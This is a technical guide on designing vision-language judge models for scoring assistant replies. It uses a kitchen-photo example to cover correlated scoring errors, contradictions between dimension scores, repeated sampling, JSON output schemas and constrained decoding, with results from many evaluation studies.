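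Training has had mixed results. Park and colleagues reduced Flex-Judge's errors from 23.5% to 14.3% with about 3,000 training examples. Each example contained a correct reply, a version with a visual error, and a version with errors in both vision and reasoning, and the judge learned to rank them in that order. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 examples with fault labels, but its accuracy on single faults hardly changed. The smaller dataset may have been effective because it contrasted nearly identical replies, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

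Zhou improved hazard detection by making the decision depend on the distance information inside the model. This raised Qwen's specificity from 0.36 to 0.58 at the same sensitivity, and worked better than changing the decision threshold. The method requires access to the model's activations, so teams that use a judge through a commercial interface usually can't apply it.

Adding more judges doesn't reliably help either. Liu and Zhang gave GPT-4o the reviews of several weaker judges, and its agreement with the debate was lower than when it worked alone. Choosing only the more reliable judges for each category didn't solve the problem.

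### One misreading can affect every score

Suppose glare in the kitchen photo causes the judge to wrongly detect a knife lying loose and a kettle boiling. The warnings then seem necessary, and the polite wording may seem too casual for the danger.

| | Helpfulness | Tone | Over-alerting | Mean, with over-alerting reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the photo correctly | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.67 |
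| Judge misreads the photo | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4.67 |

All three scores are wrong, and the mean is one point too high. In a joint call, a single misreading can cause this, especially if the judge describes the scene before scoring. The scores may look consistent because they all follow from the same mistake.

With separate calls, the judge reads the photo three times, but whether that helps depends on why it misreads. Suppose each call has a 10% chance of misreading the photo, and a misreading makes its score wrong. If the errors are independent, all three scores are wrong for only 0.1% of replies, but at least one is wrong for 27.1%. If the same difficult photos mislead the judge every time, all three are wrong for 10% of replies, as in a joint call. The average is 0.3 wrong scores per reply in both cases, though errors spread across more replies may be easier to notice.

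Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that repeated errors are common. When they sent the same request three times with random variation enabled, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same diagnosis every time in 87.6% of cases. Since it was right in only about 24.6% of cases, it must have repeated a wrong diagnosis in at least roughly 63%. The equivalent minimum is about 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13% for GPT-5.4. These estimates are rough because the repeated requests covered only a sample of the benchmark, and not every wrong diagnosis came from misreading the image. Calls about different dimensions also use different rubrics, so their errors could vary more than those of identical requests.

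If a two-stage design gives every call the same scene description, the calls will all share any mistake in it. But a person can check that one short description against the photo before trusting any of the scores. A second photo from another angle could also help, since it may not have the glare that caused the misreading.

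## What happens when the partial judgments disagree?

Some disagreements are correct, because a reply can be good on one dimension and bad on another. Others are contradictions, where at least one judgment must be wrong, and some are noise that would change if the team repeated the request. Rules and code can catch or prevent many contradictions, but consistent judgments may still be wrong. Most of the evidence on repairs comes from text judges.

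### Trade-offs and contradictions

The kitchen reply scored 4 for helpfulness, 5 for tone and 4 for over-alerting. These scores describe a trade-off, since one reply to a photo can be correct and polite but also give needless warnings. Judgments contradict each other when they could not all be true of the same reply and photo.

| Contradiction | Kitchen example | Where it is more likely |
|---|---|---|
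| Two calls describe the image differently | The helpfulness call accepts the kettle warning because "steam is rising"; the over-alerting call penalizes it because the kettle is cold | Separate calls |
| A justification doesn't match its score | "Three needless warnings in a row", with an over-alerting score of 2, the level for one mild caution | Either arrangement; with a weak judge, joint calls |
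| An overall score doesn't follow from its parts | Scores of 4, 5 and 4, with an overall score of 5 where the team's formula gives 3.67 | Wherever the judge writes the overall score, above all in a call of its own |

Whether two scores contradict each other can depend on the rubric's wording. In the original kitchen rubric, a 5 for helpfulness contradicts a 5 for over-alerting, because an answer can't be direct if warnings crowd it out. If the team deletes "direct" from the helpfulness scale to reduce the overlap, the same two scores become a legitimate trade-off.

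Separate calls can describe the photo differently because neither request contains the other's description. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) gives an example from a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model correctly answered no when asked whether a scene had more people on the sidewalk than cars on the road, but it answered "greater" when asked whether the number of people was greater or less than the number of cars.

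In a joint call, a judge that reports steam from the kettle when scoring one dimension will tend to repeat that claim when it scores over-alerting. If there is no steam, both scores are wrong but the reply contains no contradiction, so agreement within one reply is weak evidence that the judge read the photo correctly. If two separate calls disagree about the kettle, a person at least knows which part of the photo to check.

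A judge can identify a problem in its justification and still give a score that doesn't reflect it. In two cases in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a text benchmark of students' mathematics, the judge named the student's key error but still scored the work too high. Mismatches are also likely on reversed scales, where a lower score is better. For example, a judge may write "no needless warnings" and then give over-alerting a 5, as if 5 were the best score.

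Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured mismatches between text judges' explanations and their verdicts. Given the response and the criterion, a larger model checked whether the judge's explanation supported its verdict. The explanation had to support every part of the criterion to justify a verdict that the response met it, but had to identify only one missing part to justify a verdict that it didn't.

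Joint calls made these mismatches much more common for a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, and had mixed effects on the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Explanations matched yes-or-no verdicts more often than scores from 0 to 10 in seven of eight settings, so a five-point scale may be more prone to mismatches than a checklist. The auditor is also a model, so some of the mismatches may be its own mistakes.

A judge that gives the overall score in a separate call can't base it on the dimension scores, because the request doesn't contain them. In a joint call, the judge can see the dimension scores it has written but may still not base the overall score on them, as the low schematic adherence measured by Feuer and colleagues showed.

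### Separating contradiction from noise

A single pair of conflicting calls doesn't show whether the conflict is stable. Suppose a team sends the helpfulness and over-alerting requests ten times each. If one helpfulness response mentions steam and the other nine mention a cold kettle, the original conflict was noise. If all ten helpfulness responses mention steam and all ten over-alerting responses describe a cold kettle, more repetitions won't resolve the conflict.

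For judges that see images or video, the amount of noise varies widely:

- In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), models compared pairs of images three times. Claude's ranking changed in 1% to 2% of pairs, and most models' rankings changed in fewer than 10%.
- Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to screen home videos of children. Between repeated runs, 16% to 37% of clips changed label, depending on the set-up.
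- *WorldJen* (2026) had a judge score 300 generated videos on 16 dimensions twice. The overall means were 4.104 and 4.109.

A mean can stay almost unchanged while individual scores vary, because increases and decreases cancel out. This caution also applies to *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), where average scores for helpfulness and safety awareness in dialogues with images barely changed across three rounds of scoring. Such results are reassuring when comparing assistants, but much less so when deciding whether to block a single reply.

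Li and colleagues found that the labels on their clips changed even at temperature 0, which should minimize random variation. They attribute this to the provider's servers, where the software's grouping of requests can slightly alter the calculations. A team that uses a judge through a commercial API can't fix this.

Text judges show a similar range. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) repeated a joint request with around a hundred yes-or-no items, and 91.0% of verdicts were the same all three times. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), where judges gave holistic scores, at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score over ten runs. Zhang and colleagues found that joint calls were less repeatable than separate calls in seven of eight settings.

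### How many verdicts change with the arrangement?

When Rao and Callison-Burch compared joint and separate calls on text, they also counted how many individual verdicts changed. They then repeated the same joint requests for 106 texts, about 10% of the total, to estimate how much change to expect from noise alone.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between joint and separate calls | Verdicts that change when the joint request is repeated | Cross-mode excess (95% interval) |
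|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 points (6.1 to 12.7) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.4) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 points (6.5 to 14.1) |

The cross-mode excess is calculated only on the sampled texts. The first figure covers all the texts and the repeats cover only a sample, so subtracting the repeat figure from the first would be misleading. For Luna, the separate calls agreed with the original joint run on 77.1% of the sampled verdicts and with the repeated joint run on 76.4%, a mean of about 76.7%. The two joint runs agreed with each other on 86.2%, so the excess is 9.5 points. It would average zero if switching between joint and separate calls had no more effect than sending the same request again.

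All three intervals exclude zero, so the difference is unlikely to be ordinary noise. But part of the difference could come from changes to the models or their hosting during the eight days between the separate and joint calls.

Switching the arrangement changed almost a quarter of verdicts for Luna and DeepSeek, but average accuracy mostly stayed within a few points. Accuracy can change this little because some changes correct a mistake, some introduce one, and some replace one wrong level with another. A team that acts on individual scores should therefore expect a switch to affect many more replies than the change in accuracy suggests.

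### The error of a composite score

Let e1, e2 and e3 be the errors in helpfulness, tone and over-alerting, each the judge's score minus the correct score. If a composite score weights the three by w1, w2 and w3, its error is w1·e1 + w2·e2 + w3·e3. The variance of that error is

w1²·Var(e1) + w2²·Var(e2) + w3²·Var(e3) + 2·w1·w2·Cov(e1, e2) + 2·w1·w3·Cov(e1, e3) + 2·w2·w3·Cov(e2, e3)

Suppose the composite is a plain mean, so each weight is 1/3, and each error has a standard deviation of 0.6, or a variance of 0.36. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each covariance is 0.36ρ, and the variance of the composite's error becomes

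(3 · 0.36 + 6 · 0.36ρ) / 9 = 0.12 + 0.24ρ

If the errors are independent, the average of the three scores has a variance of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.35. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, these rise to 0.24 and 0.49. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be 0.6, the same as for a single score.

This calculation assumes that all three scores already run in the same direction. Reversing the over-alerting score turns an error of +1 into −1, so every covariance between over-alerting and another dimension changes sign:

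Cov(e1, −e3) = −Cov(e1, e3)

The effect on the composite depends on why the errors are related. In the table, helpfulness and tone errors have a correlation of 0.5 except in the independent case.

| Source of the errors | Correlation of over-alerting errors with the other two | The same correlation after reversal | Standard deviation of the composite's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is too kind or too harsh about the whole reply | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.49 |
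| Independent errors | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| The judge repeats similar digits | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.28 |

When a judge is too lenient, all three errors raise the composite after the reversal. If the team forgot to reverse the scale, the errors would partly cancel and the composite would appear more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.28, but needless warnings would then raise the composite.

Unequal weights also matter. In *Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns*, Abdoli, Cilibrasi and Al-Shikh (2025) had GPT models compare machine-written image descriptions with human-written ones. They calculated the overall score as 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × completeness − 1.0 × hallucination penalty, limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the three errors are independent and equally large, the penalty contributes 66% of the error variance before the limit applies, because each error's variance is multiplied by the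 square of its weight. With such a formula, making the penalty more reliable improves the overall score's reliability most.

### Preventing contradictions

No single repair covers every kind of disagreement.

| Repair | What it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency rules | Judgments that can't both be true | Which of them is wrong, and errors that agree with each other |
| One shared description of the image | Conflicting accounts of the photo | Mistakes in the description |
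| Overall score computed in code | An overall score that doesn't follow from its parts | Errors in the parts |
| Repeated sampling | Run-to-run noise | Errors that recur in every run |
| Re-asking about conflicting dimensions | Some contradictions, with few extra calls | Errors that cause no conflict |

Code can apply a rule about scores, such as flagging any reply that scores 5 on both helpfulness and over-alerting. Comparing a justification with its score usually takes a second model, like Zhang and colleagues' auditor. Either way, the rule should flag the reply and leave the scores alone, because a disagreement doesn't show which part is wrong. For example, if the justification lists three needless warnings but the over-alerting score is 2, raising the score to 4 would be a mistake if the reply contained only one mild caution.

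Computing the overall score in code guarantees that it follows from the dimension scores. Zhang and colleagues do this for yes-or-no criteria by adding the weights of the criteria that the response meets and dividing by the sum of the positive weights. Criteria for undesirable behaviour have negative weights. If naming the right tin is worth 5, courtesy 2 and needless warnings −3, the kitchen reply gets (5 + 2 − 3) / 7, or 0.57. They also instruct the judge to decide whether the undesirable behaviour is present, rather than whether the response is good, which guards against the reversed-scale mistake.

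Li and colleagues combined a shared description with a score computed in code. Their system works in three steps:

1. A vision-language model watches the video and writes a table of timed observations, including typical behaviour that counts against a diagnosis.
2. A text model adjusts the table for the child's age. It can lower the confidence of an observation but can't delete it.
3. A fixed formula adds up the evidence and assigns a risk category.

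The system labelled 32 of 43 clips correctly in all three runs, compared with 26 for a direct prompt. The direct prompt wrongly flagged 9 of the 31 typically developing children in all three runs, while the system flagged none of them that consistently. It still missed three autistic children in every run. The sample is small, but the design has the clear advantage that its formula adds no noise. Any remaining variation comes from the table, where a person can check it against the video.

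For the kitchen photo, an equivalent table would list the evidence for and against each hazard, and every scoring call would receive it. The team should also give every call the same form of input. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 multimodal models on the same information as an image, as text and as a mixture, and none reasoned consistently across the three. If one call gets the photo and another gets only the table, that difference alone could make their scores conflict.

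### Repeated sampling

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, April 2026), a text study, tested how much averaging several scores improves a judge. In each of 1,753 examples, GPT-5.4 scored four replies from 1 to 10, each in its own call. The judge was correct only if the best reply had the highest mean score, and a tie for first place counted as wrong.

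| Scores averaged per reply | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% |
| 3 | 78.4% |
| 5 | 80.1% |
| 8 | 81.5% |

Eight scores cost only 5.0 times as much as one, because the provider charged for the input once. Averaging eight scores also raised accuracy at temperature 0, from 72.5% to 77.1%.

These gains may not carry over to the kitchen rubric. With eight scores, ties fell from 353 to 77 while correct choices rose by only about 170, so breaking ties could account for the whole improvement. When a judge scores a single reply for over-alerting, there is no tie to break, and averaging can only make the score less noisy. Adding one sentence to the instructions about what to look for also raised accuracy with a single score to 74.7%, at almost no extra cost.

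Repeating a joint call can also give a more precise composite than making the same number of separate calls. In the earlier example, errors in a joint call have a correlation of 0.5. If all the error is run-to-run noise, one joint call gives a composite with a variance of 0.24. Averaging three joint calls divides this variance by three, for a standard deviation of 0.28, while three separate calls, one per dimension, give a standard deviation of 0.35. This comparison assumes that the individual scores are equally noisy either way. If the joint call also has a steady bias, averaging will not remove it.

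### Why repetition doesn't remove a shared bias

Suppose a judge's score in run k is the correct score plus a constant bias b plus noise with variance σ² that is independent between runs. Averaging K runs gives a mean squared error of

b² + σ²/K

The second term shrinks as K grows, but b² stays the same. If the correct over-alerting score is 4 and the judge averages 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the typical error (the square root of this formula) is 1.62 for one run and 1.51 for eight, and no number of runs would bring it below 1.5.

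Majority voting increases the error rate when each call is more likely to be wrong than right. If the photo is so misleading that each call has a 70% chance of misreading the kettle in it, the majority of three independent calls is wrong 78% of the time. If each call has only a 30% chance of misreading it, voting lowers the error rate to 22%.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit with text judges that checked research reports and records of coding work. Voting gained most of its benefit within three to five votes, and further votes couldn't correct a judge's consistent mistakes. Lail's results are similar. GPT-5.4 mini chose the same reply as the full model in 65.1% of examples with one score per reply and 78.7% with eight, but agreement had almost stopped rising by then. Lail attributes the remaining disagreement,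 about a fifth of examples, to systematic differences between the models.

A judge that scores consistently can still be biased. *GREP* (2026), a method for evaluating generated rooms, scored 12 scenes five times each with GPT-5.6 Sol, and differences between repeats made up 8% of the variance in scores. On another set of rooms, the typical standard deviation across repeated scores was 0.1 points for Claude Fable 5 and 2.9 for Sol. The two judges mostly agreed on which rooms were better but gave different absolute scores. At least one judge's absolute scores must be wrong, and repeating the calls to either judge wouldn't show which.

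Using several different models can help if they make different mistakes, but the evidence on that is mixed. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three strong judges overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding. Rao and Callison-Burch, however, found that the median verdict of their three judges in joint calls was less accurate than the best single judge on all nine panels. Peng and colleagues had removed ambiguous and subjective criteria, while many of Rao and Callison-Burch's criteria use graded scales, on which their judges all tended to score too low. Over-alerting, scored on a five-point scale, is closer to these graded criteria.

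Models can also agree because they share habits. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), a text study with three leading judges, found a correlation of 0.99 between their rankings of 32 models. The correlation between their scores on individual outputs was only 0.72, and much of the agreement came from giving the judges the same rubric structure. If every judge gives higher scores to specific, helpful-sounding detail, all of them may score the warning about the stored knife highly.

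### Asking again only where judgments conflict

Re-asking about only the conflicting dimensions costs less than repeating every call, but it depends on disagreement being a good sign of error. Lail tested a related idea by making more calls to the full model when the mini model's scores for a reply varied. With at most two full-model calls per reply on average, this method reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Averaging eight mini scores reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost. Variation was only a weak sign of a wrong choice (its correlation with correctness was −0.13). A direct contradiction about the kettle may be a better sign than a spread of scores, but none of these studies tested that.

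If the second request shows the judge both earlier scores and asks it to reconcile them, those scores may influence its answer, as prior scores did in Kapetanovic and colleagues' anchoring experiments. A neutral question such as "What can you see around the kettle's spout?" avoids this. The judge can then score helpfulness and over-alerting again, with its answer to that question included in both requests.

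The team should also limit the number of attempts, and a person should review the photo after one failed attempt. If the team keeps asking until the scores agree, it will select for consistency, and a judge that usually misreads the kettle will eventually give two matching wrong accounts. The reviewer should also check a random sample of unflagged replies, because joint replies that are consistent but wrong will never trigger a second request.

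## How should the JSON reply and its justification fields be designed?

A good default is a short schema in which the judge first records what the image shows, then writes a justification and a score for each dimension. Code then computes the overall score. Software can force a reply to fit the schema, but that doesn't make the scores correct. The evidence for putting the justification before the score is mixed, and a justification doesn't prove what caused a score. The experiments cited here used only text, except for a test with black images and a benchmark in which some problems include an image or a PDF. The experiments on formatting mostly tested maths and logic rather than judging.

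### Asking, validating and constraining

A team can ask for JSON in the prompt, check each reply, or restrict what the judge can write. The restrictions apply to tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time.

| Method | How it works | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | The prompt describes the fields | Nothing | Missing fields, extra text, a score of "4/5" |
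| JSON mode | A setting of the provider's service makes the judge write JSON | A finished reply that code can read | Wrong field names, a missing dimension, a score of 7 |
| Validating | Code compares the reply with the schema and rejects mismatches | No malformed reply enters the data | Each rejection means another request or a gap |
| Constraining | At every step, software blocks the tokens that would break the schema | A finished reply with the right fields and permitted values | A reply that hits the token limit, and wrong scores |

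If the judge's reply has no fixed format, code has to search the prose for a verdict. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, tries six kinds of pattern in turn. As a last resort, it takes whichever of "correct" and "incorrect" appears last, which would give the wrong verdict for "It would be a mistake to call this correct."

Suppose the judge is about to write its over-alerting score. It gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "3" 0.2, "5" 0.1, and other text, such as "four", 0.2. To enforce the constraint, the software blocks the other text and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.8, which raises "4" to 0.625, "3" to 0.25 and "5" to 0.125. All three scores become more likely, but their ratios don't change, so if the correct score is 3, the judge is still two and a half times as likely to write 4.

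Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove the general result. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning so far and Y* the correct answer. Then

P(Y* | x, R, constrained) = P(Y* | x, R) / Z*

Z* is the total probability of the tokens the schema allows at each step, multiplied across all the tokens of the correct answer. In the example it is 0.8. Since Z* can't exceed 1, the constraint never makes the correct answer less likely, as long as the schema permits that answer and the reasoning stays the same.

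Constraining a model's output can produce more valid replies without improving accuracy. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that constraining six open-weight models raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy on maths, science and logic questions fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

### A schema for the kitchen reply

Suppose the assistant replies, "Of course! The tomatoes are in the second tin from the left. Be careful, there is a knife near the tins. Keep your hand away from the blade. The kettle may be hot." The following schema covers all three dimensions in a joint call.

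```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "image_evidence": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "object": { "type": "string" },
          "observation": { "type": "string" }
        },
        "required": ["object", "observation"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    },
    "helpfulness": { "$ref": "#/$defs/assessment" },
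    "tone": { "$ref": "#/$defs/assessment" },
    "over_alerting": { "$ref": "#/$defs/assessment" }
  },
  "required": ["image_evidence", "helpfulness", "tone", "over_alerting"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "$defs": {
    "assessment": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "quotes": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } },
        "justification": { "type": "string" },
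        "score": { "enum": ["1", "2", "3", "4", "5", "cannot_assess"] }
      },
      "required": ["quotes", "justification", "score"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  }
}
```

A good judge might fill it in like this:

```json
{
  "image_evidence": [
    { "object": "tomato tin", "observation": "second from left, label readable" },
    { "object": "knife", "observation": "in a knife block, blade covered" },
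    { "object": "kettle", "observation": "off its base, no steam visible" }
  ],
  "helpfulness": {
    "quotes": ["second tin from the left"],
    "justification": "Names the right tin, but adds three warnings the user did not need.",
    "score": "4"
  },
  "tone": {
    "quotes": ["Of course!"],
    "justification": "Courteous throughout and never condescending.",
    "score": "5"
  },
  "over_alerting": {
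    "quotes": ["there is a knife near the tins", "Keep your hand away from the blade", "The kettle may be hot"],
    "justification": "Three warnings about a stored knife and a kettle not in use. The answer comes first and is easy to find.",
    "score": "4"
  }
}
```

The **image evidence** field comes first so that all three assessments can draw on the same facts. In it, the judge records observations that a person can check against the photo, such as "in a knife block", rather than conclusions such as "safe". With separate calls, a first stage can produce this list, and the schema for each scoring request then needs only one dimension.

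Code can check that every quoted phrase appears in the assistant's reply, which catches invented quotes without a second model. The list of quotes may be empty, because a fault can be something the reply leaves out. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar rules for a judge that annotates reasoning traces. That judge quotes verbatim where it can and returns an empty value for any field with no relevant content.

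Limiting each score to a fixed list of values rules out replies such as 4.5, 7 and "4/5". The scores are strings so that they can be in the same list as "cannot_assess". Each level still needs its full description in the prompt, because the schema contains only the labels.

The schema should let the judge answer "cannot_assess". Nguyen and colleagues' proof applies only if the schema permits the correct answer, and when the photo is black, no number for over-alerting is correct. Suppose the judge would write "cannot_assess" with a probability of 0.7, "1" (a perfect score) with 0.2 and "3" with 0.1. If the schema lacks "cannot_assess", the probability of "1" rises to 0.67, so an unreadable photo will probably get a perfect score.

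Judges use such an option less often than they should, as Lee, Park and Im found with black images. Code should therefore check for blank or corrupt images before sending them to the judge.

The JSON reply should not include an overall score. Code calculates it from the three dimension scores, which gives 3.67 as before. If any dimension comes back as "cannot_assess", the code should leave the overall score blank. Averaging the other two would raise it to 4.5 just because the judge couldn't see the kettle.

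If the judge had written "1" for over-alerting and left everything else unchanged, the reply would still fit the schema. The average would be 4.67, and the justification would contradict the score.

A validator accepts a reply with the score before the justification, because the fields of a JSON object are unordered. Many constrained-generation tools follow the order in the schema, but a team should check the field order in real replies.

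### Other published layouts

Published judges make different choices about what to include.

| Design | What the judge returns | Who computes the overall result |
|---|---|---|
| Score-explanation pairs | A score and an explanation for every criterion, in one JSON reply | The model, in a further prompt |
| Typed schema | An explanation, then "A", "B" or "tie" | No combination needed |
| Score with confidence | A score and a confidence for each criterion, both from 0 to 1 | A formula |
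| Bare score | One integer | No combination needed |

The score-explanation pairs come from *Large Language Models Are Active Critics in NLG Evaluation* (Xu, Hu and Jiang, 2024). Its prompt deliberately lets the judge consider how the criteria relate to each other. That may suit the paper's goal of predicting one overall human rating, but it suits the kitchen rubric poorly, because the tone score should not depend on the number of warnings. The judge also writes the overall score, which may not follow from the criterion scores.

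*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) uses the typed schema for pairwise comparisons. In its earlier free-text version, about 24% of replies had no readable verdict because long replies reached the token limit before the verdict at the end. With the schema, almost no replies failed this way. A schema doesn't raise the limit, so a team that puts scores last should still allow enough tokens and check for incomplete replies.

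Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a benchmark in which 229 of the 820 problems come with an image or a PDF, constrain their judges to a structured format and combine the results as

(1/n) · Σ sᵢ · cᵢ

Here n is the number of criteria, sᵢ is the score on criterion i and cᵢ is the judge's confidence in that score. Suppose a reply meets two criteria and fails a third. If the judge is fully confident, the result is 0.67. If the judge is only half sure about one of the criteria the reply met, the result drops to 0.5. If the judge is half sure about the failure, the result stays at 0.67. Doubt can therefore only lower a result. If a higher score means more over-alerting and the scale has not been reversed, the same formula would make a reply look better whenever the judge was unsure about its warnings. Keeping confidence in a separate field, or using "cannot_assess", avoids this.

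The shortest reply contains only a score. *LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) includes this format in its comparison. It provides no justification to audit, and a judge without hidden reasoning must produce the score without reasoning first.

### Should the justification come before the score?

Field order determines what the score can depend on, just as the order of the dimensions does in a joint call. Let x be the input, j the justification and s the score. The two orders give

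justification first: p(j | x) · p(s | x, j)

score first: p(s | x) · p(j | x, s)

When the justification comes before the score, the judge can list three warnings and then use that list to choose a level. A score written first is final before the judge writes any reasons, so the justification can support or contradict it but not change it.

Chen and colleagues tested both orders on 25 sets of machine-written dialogues, with 10 trials per set. The judge scored problems such as repetition and contradiction from 1 (none) to 10 (severe), so higher was worse, as with over-alerting. The table shows mean scores from the JSON replies for three of the four models.

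| Judge | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

For the older GPT-4, writing reasons before the score raised the score by more than 2 points, while writing them afterward made almost no difference. For GPT-4 Turbo, the order hardly mattered. Asking for reasons raised its score by almost a point even when they came after the score. The request to "point out the issues" may by itself have made the model stricter.

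The experiment had no human scores, so it shows that order can change a score but not which order is more accurate. The prompt told the judge to weigh the number of problems above their impact. When the researchers removed this and their other special rules, the differences shrank. Listing the problems first may have helped the judge apply the rule about counting them. The kitchen rubric's over-alerting levels also depend partly on the number of warnings, so writing the list first may help there too.

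Studies that add or remove the justification give conflicting results:

- In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation before the verdict made most judges less consistent. On hard comparisons, weaker judges such as Qwen3-30B suffered badly, while a few strong ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved.
- In *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (2023), asking ChatGPT for reasons first slightly lowered its performance. It wrote similar, mostly negative comments about every text, and its scores became harder to tell apart.
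- Mikhailov and colleagues found that rationales before the verdict raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points in joint calls and lowered it by 1.5 points in separate calls. The three judges that most often gave unreadable verdicts gained 7.0 points in joint calls, partly because more of their verdicts became readable. Six of the other nine judges got worse.

The ChatGPT result suggests that a justification can do harm if the judge writes the same complaint about every reply, because the score that follows then depends less on the reply. Requiring quotes and specific observations may prevent this, though none of these studies tested that.

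Field order should matter less for a judge that reasons before replying, because its score can draw on the hidden reasoning even if the score is the first visible field. The evidence for this is indirect, since neither the three studies above nor Chen and colleagues' experiment isolates field order in such a judge. Lee and colleagues found that hidden reasoning restored most of the accuracy their open models had lost to formatting. Mikhailov and colleagues found that a visible rationale brought no general benefit to their nine more reliable judges, a group that includes GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason first.

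Reading a verdict too early can also distort it. Some evaluation software takes the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token, without letting it write a reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges would not have started with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On 924 such pairs, swapping the two responses reversed the forced verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its reply first. Forcing the verdict changed overall accuracy by less than a point in most conditions, so an accuracy test alone would not have revealed the problem. A single kitchen reply has no second response to swap with, but an early score could still reflect a general tendency, such as giving most replies a 4.

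Putting the justification before the score is still the better default. It requires about as many tokens as the reverse order, and the score can then depend on the reasons already written. With a strong reasoning judge, a large gain in accuracy is unlikely.

### Do format constraints make a judge worse?

Tam and colleagues (2024) reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) puts the losses at 10% to 30% and gives one likely cause, which is that JSON mode could make the model write the answer field before it had finished reasoning. Putting the justification first in the schema avoids that problem. Critics, including the software company dottxt, replied that Tam and colleagues' comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained conditions differed in other ways.

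In 2025, Banerjee and colleagues proved that a model has less computational power if its output format allows only a limited set of answers and no reasoning. This applies to a bare score from 1 to 5, unless the judge reasons in hidden text first, but not to a schema with a free-text justification.

Lee and colleagues then separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by giving six open models the same format request with and without constrained generation. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 already showed it when the prompt just asked for the format, and 3 showed it only under constrained generation. Four newer or smaller models available through commercial services generally did better. Without constraints, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or nothing on average, while the older GPT-5 nano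 lost 5.2 points.

Constraints can still cause serious failures in some models. When software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its accuracy on maths fell by 59 points. The model often returned valid XML with a placeholder in the answer field, such as a promise to solve the problem. Its accuracy did not collapse like this with JSON, probably because its training had focused on that format.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that how much a JSON format harms a model's performance depends on how close the model is to its limits. Fan compared three prompts on 100 hard maths problems. One allowed free reasoning, one required a long JSON schema, and one asked for the same details as the schema but let the model answer in prose.

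| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Much of Haiku's loss came from replies that reached the token limit, but GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as high. Haiku's loss seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' results for the same model, but their maths problems were easier on average and their format needed only a reasoning field and an answer field. Fan's schema required the known values, the approach, and a check of every step. GPT-4o mini scored 51% in a plain JSON mode without that long schema, but only 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, because it skipped the visible reasoning.

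Nguyen and colleagues tested constraints on only the final answer. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, six Qwen models first reasoned freely. A second model then extracted the answer from the same reasoning, with or without a constraint. The constraint raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. This gain is compatible with the losses that Lee and colleagues found, because the constraint in Lee's study covered the whole reply and could change the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover that case, and they acknowledge that restricting the reasoning can help or harm.

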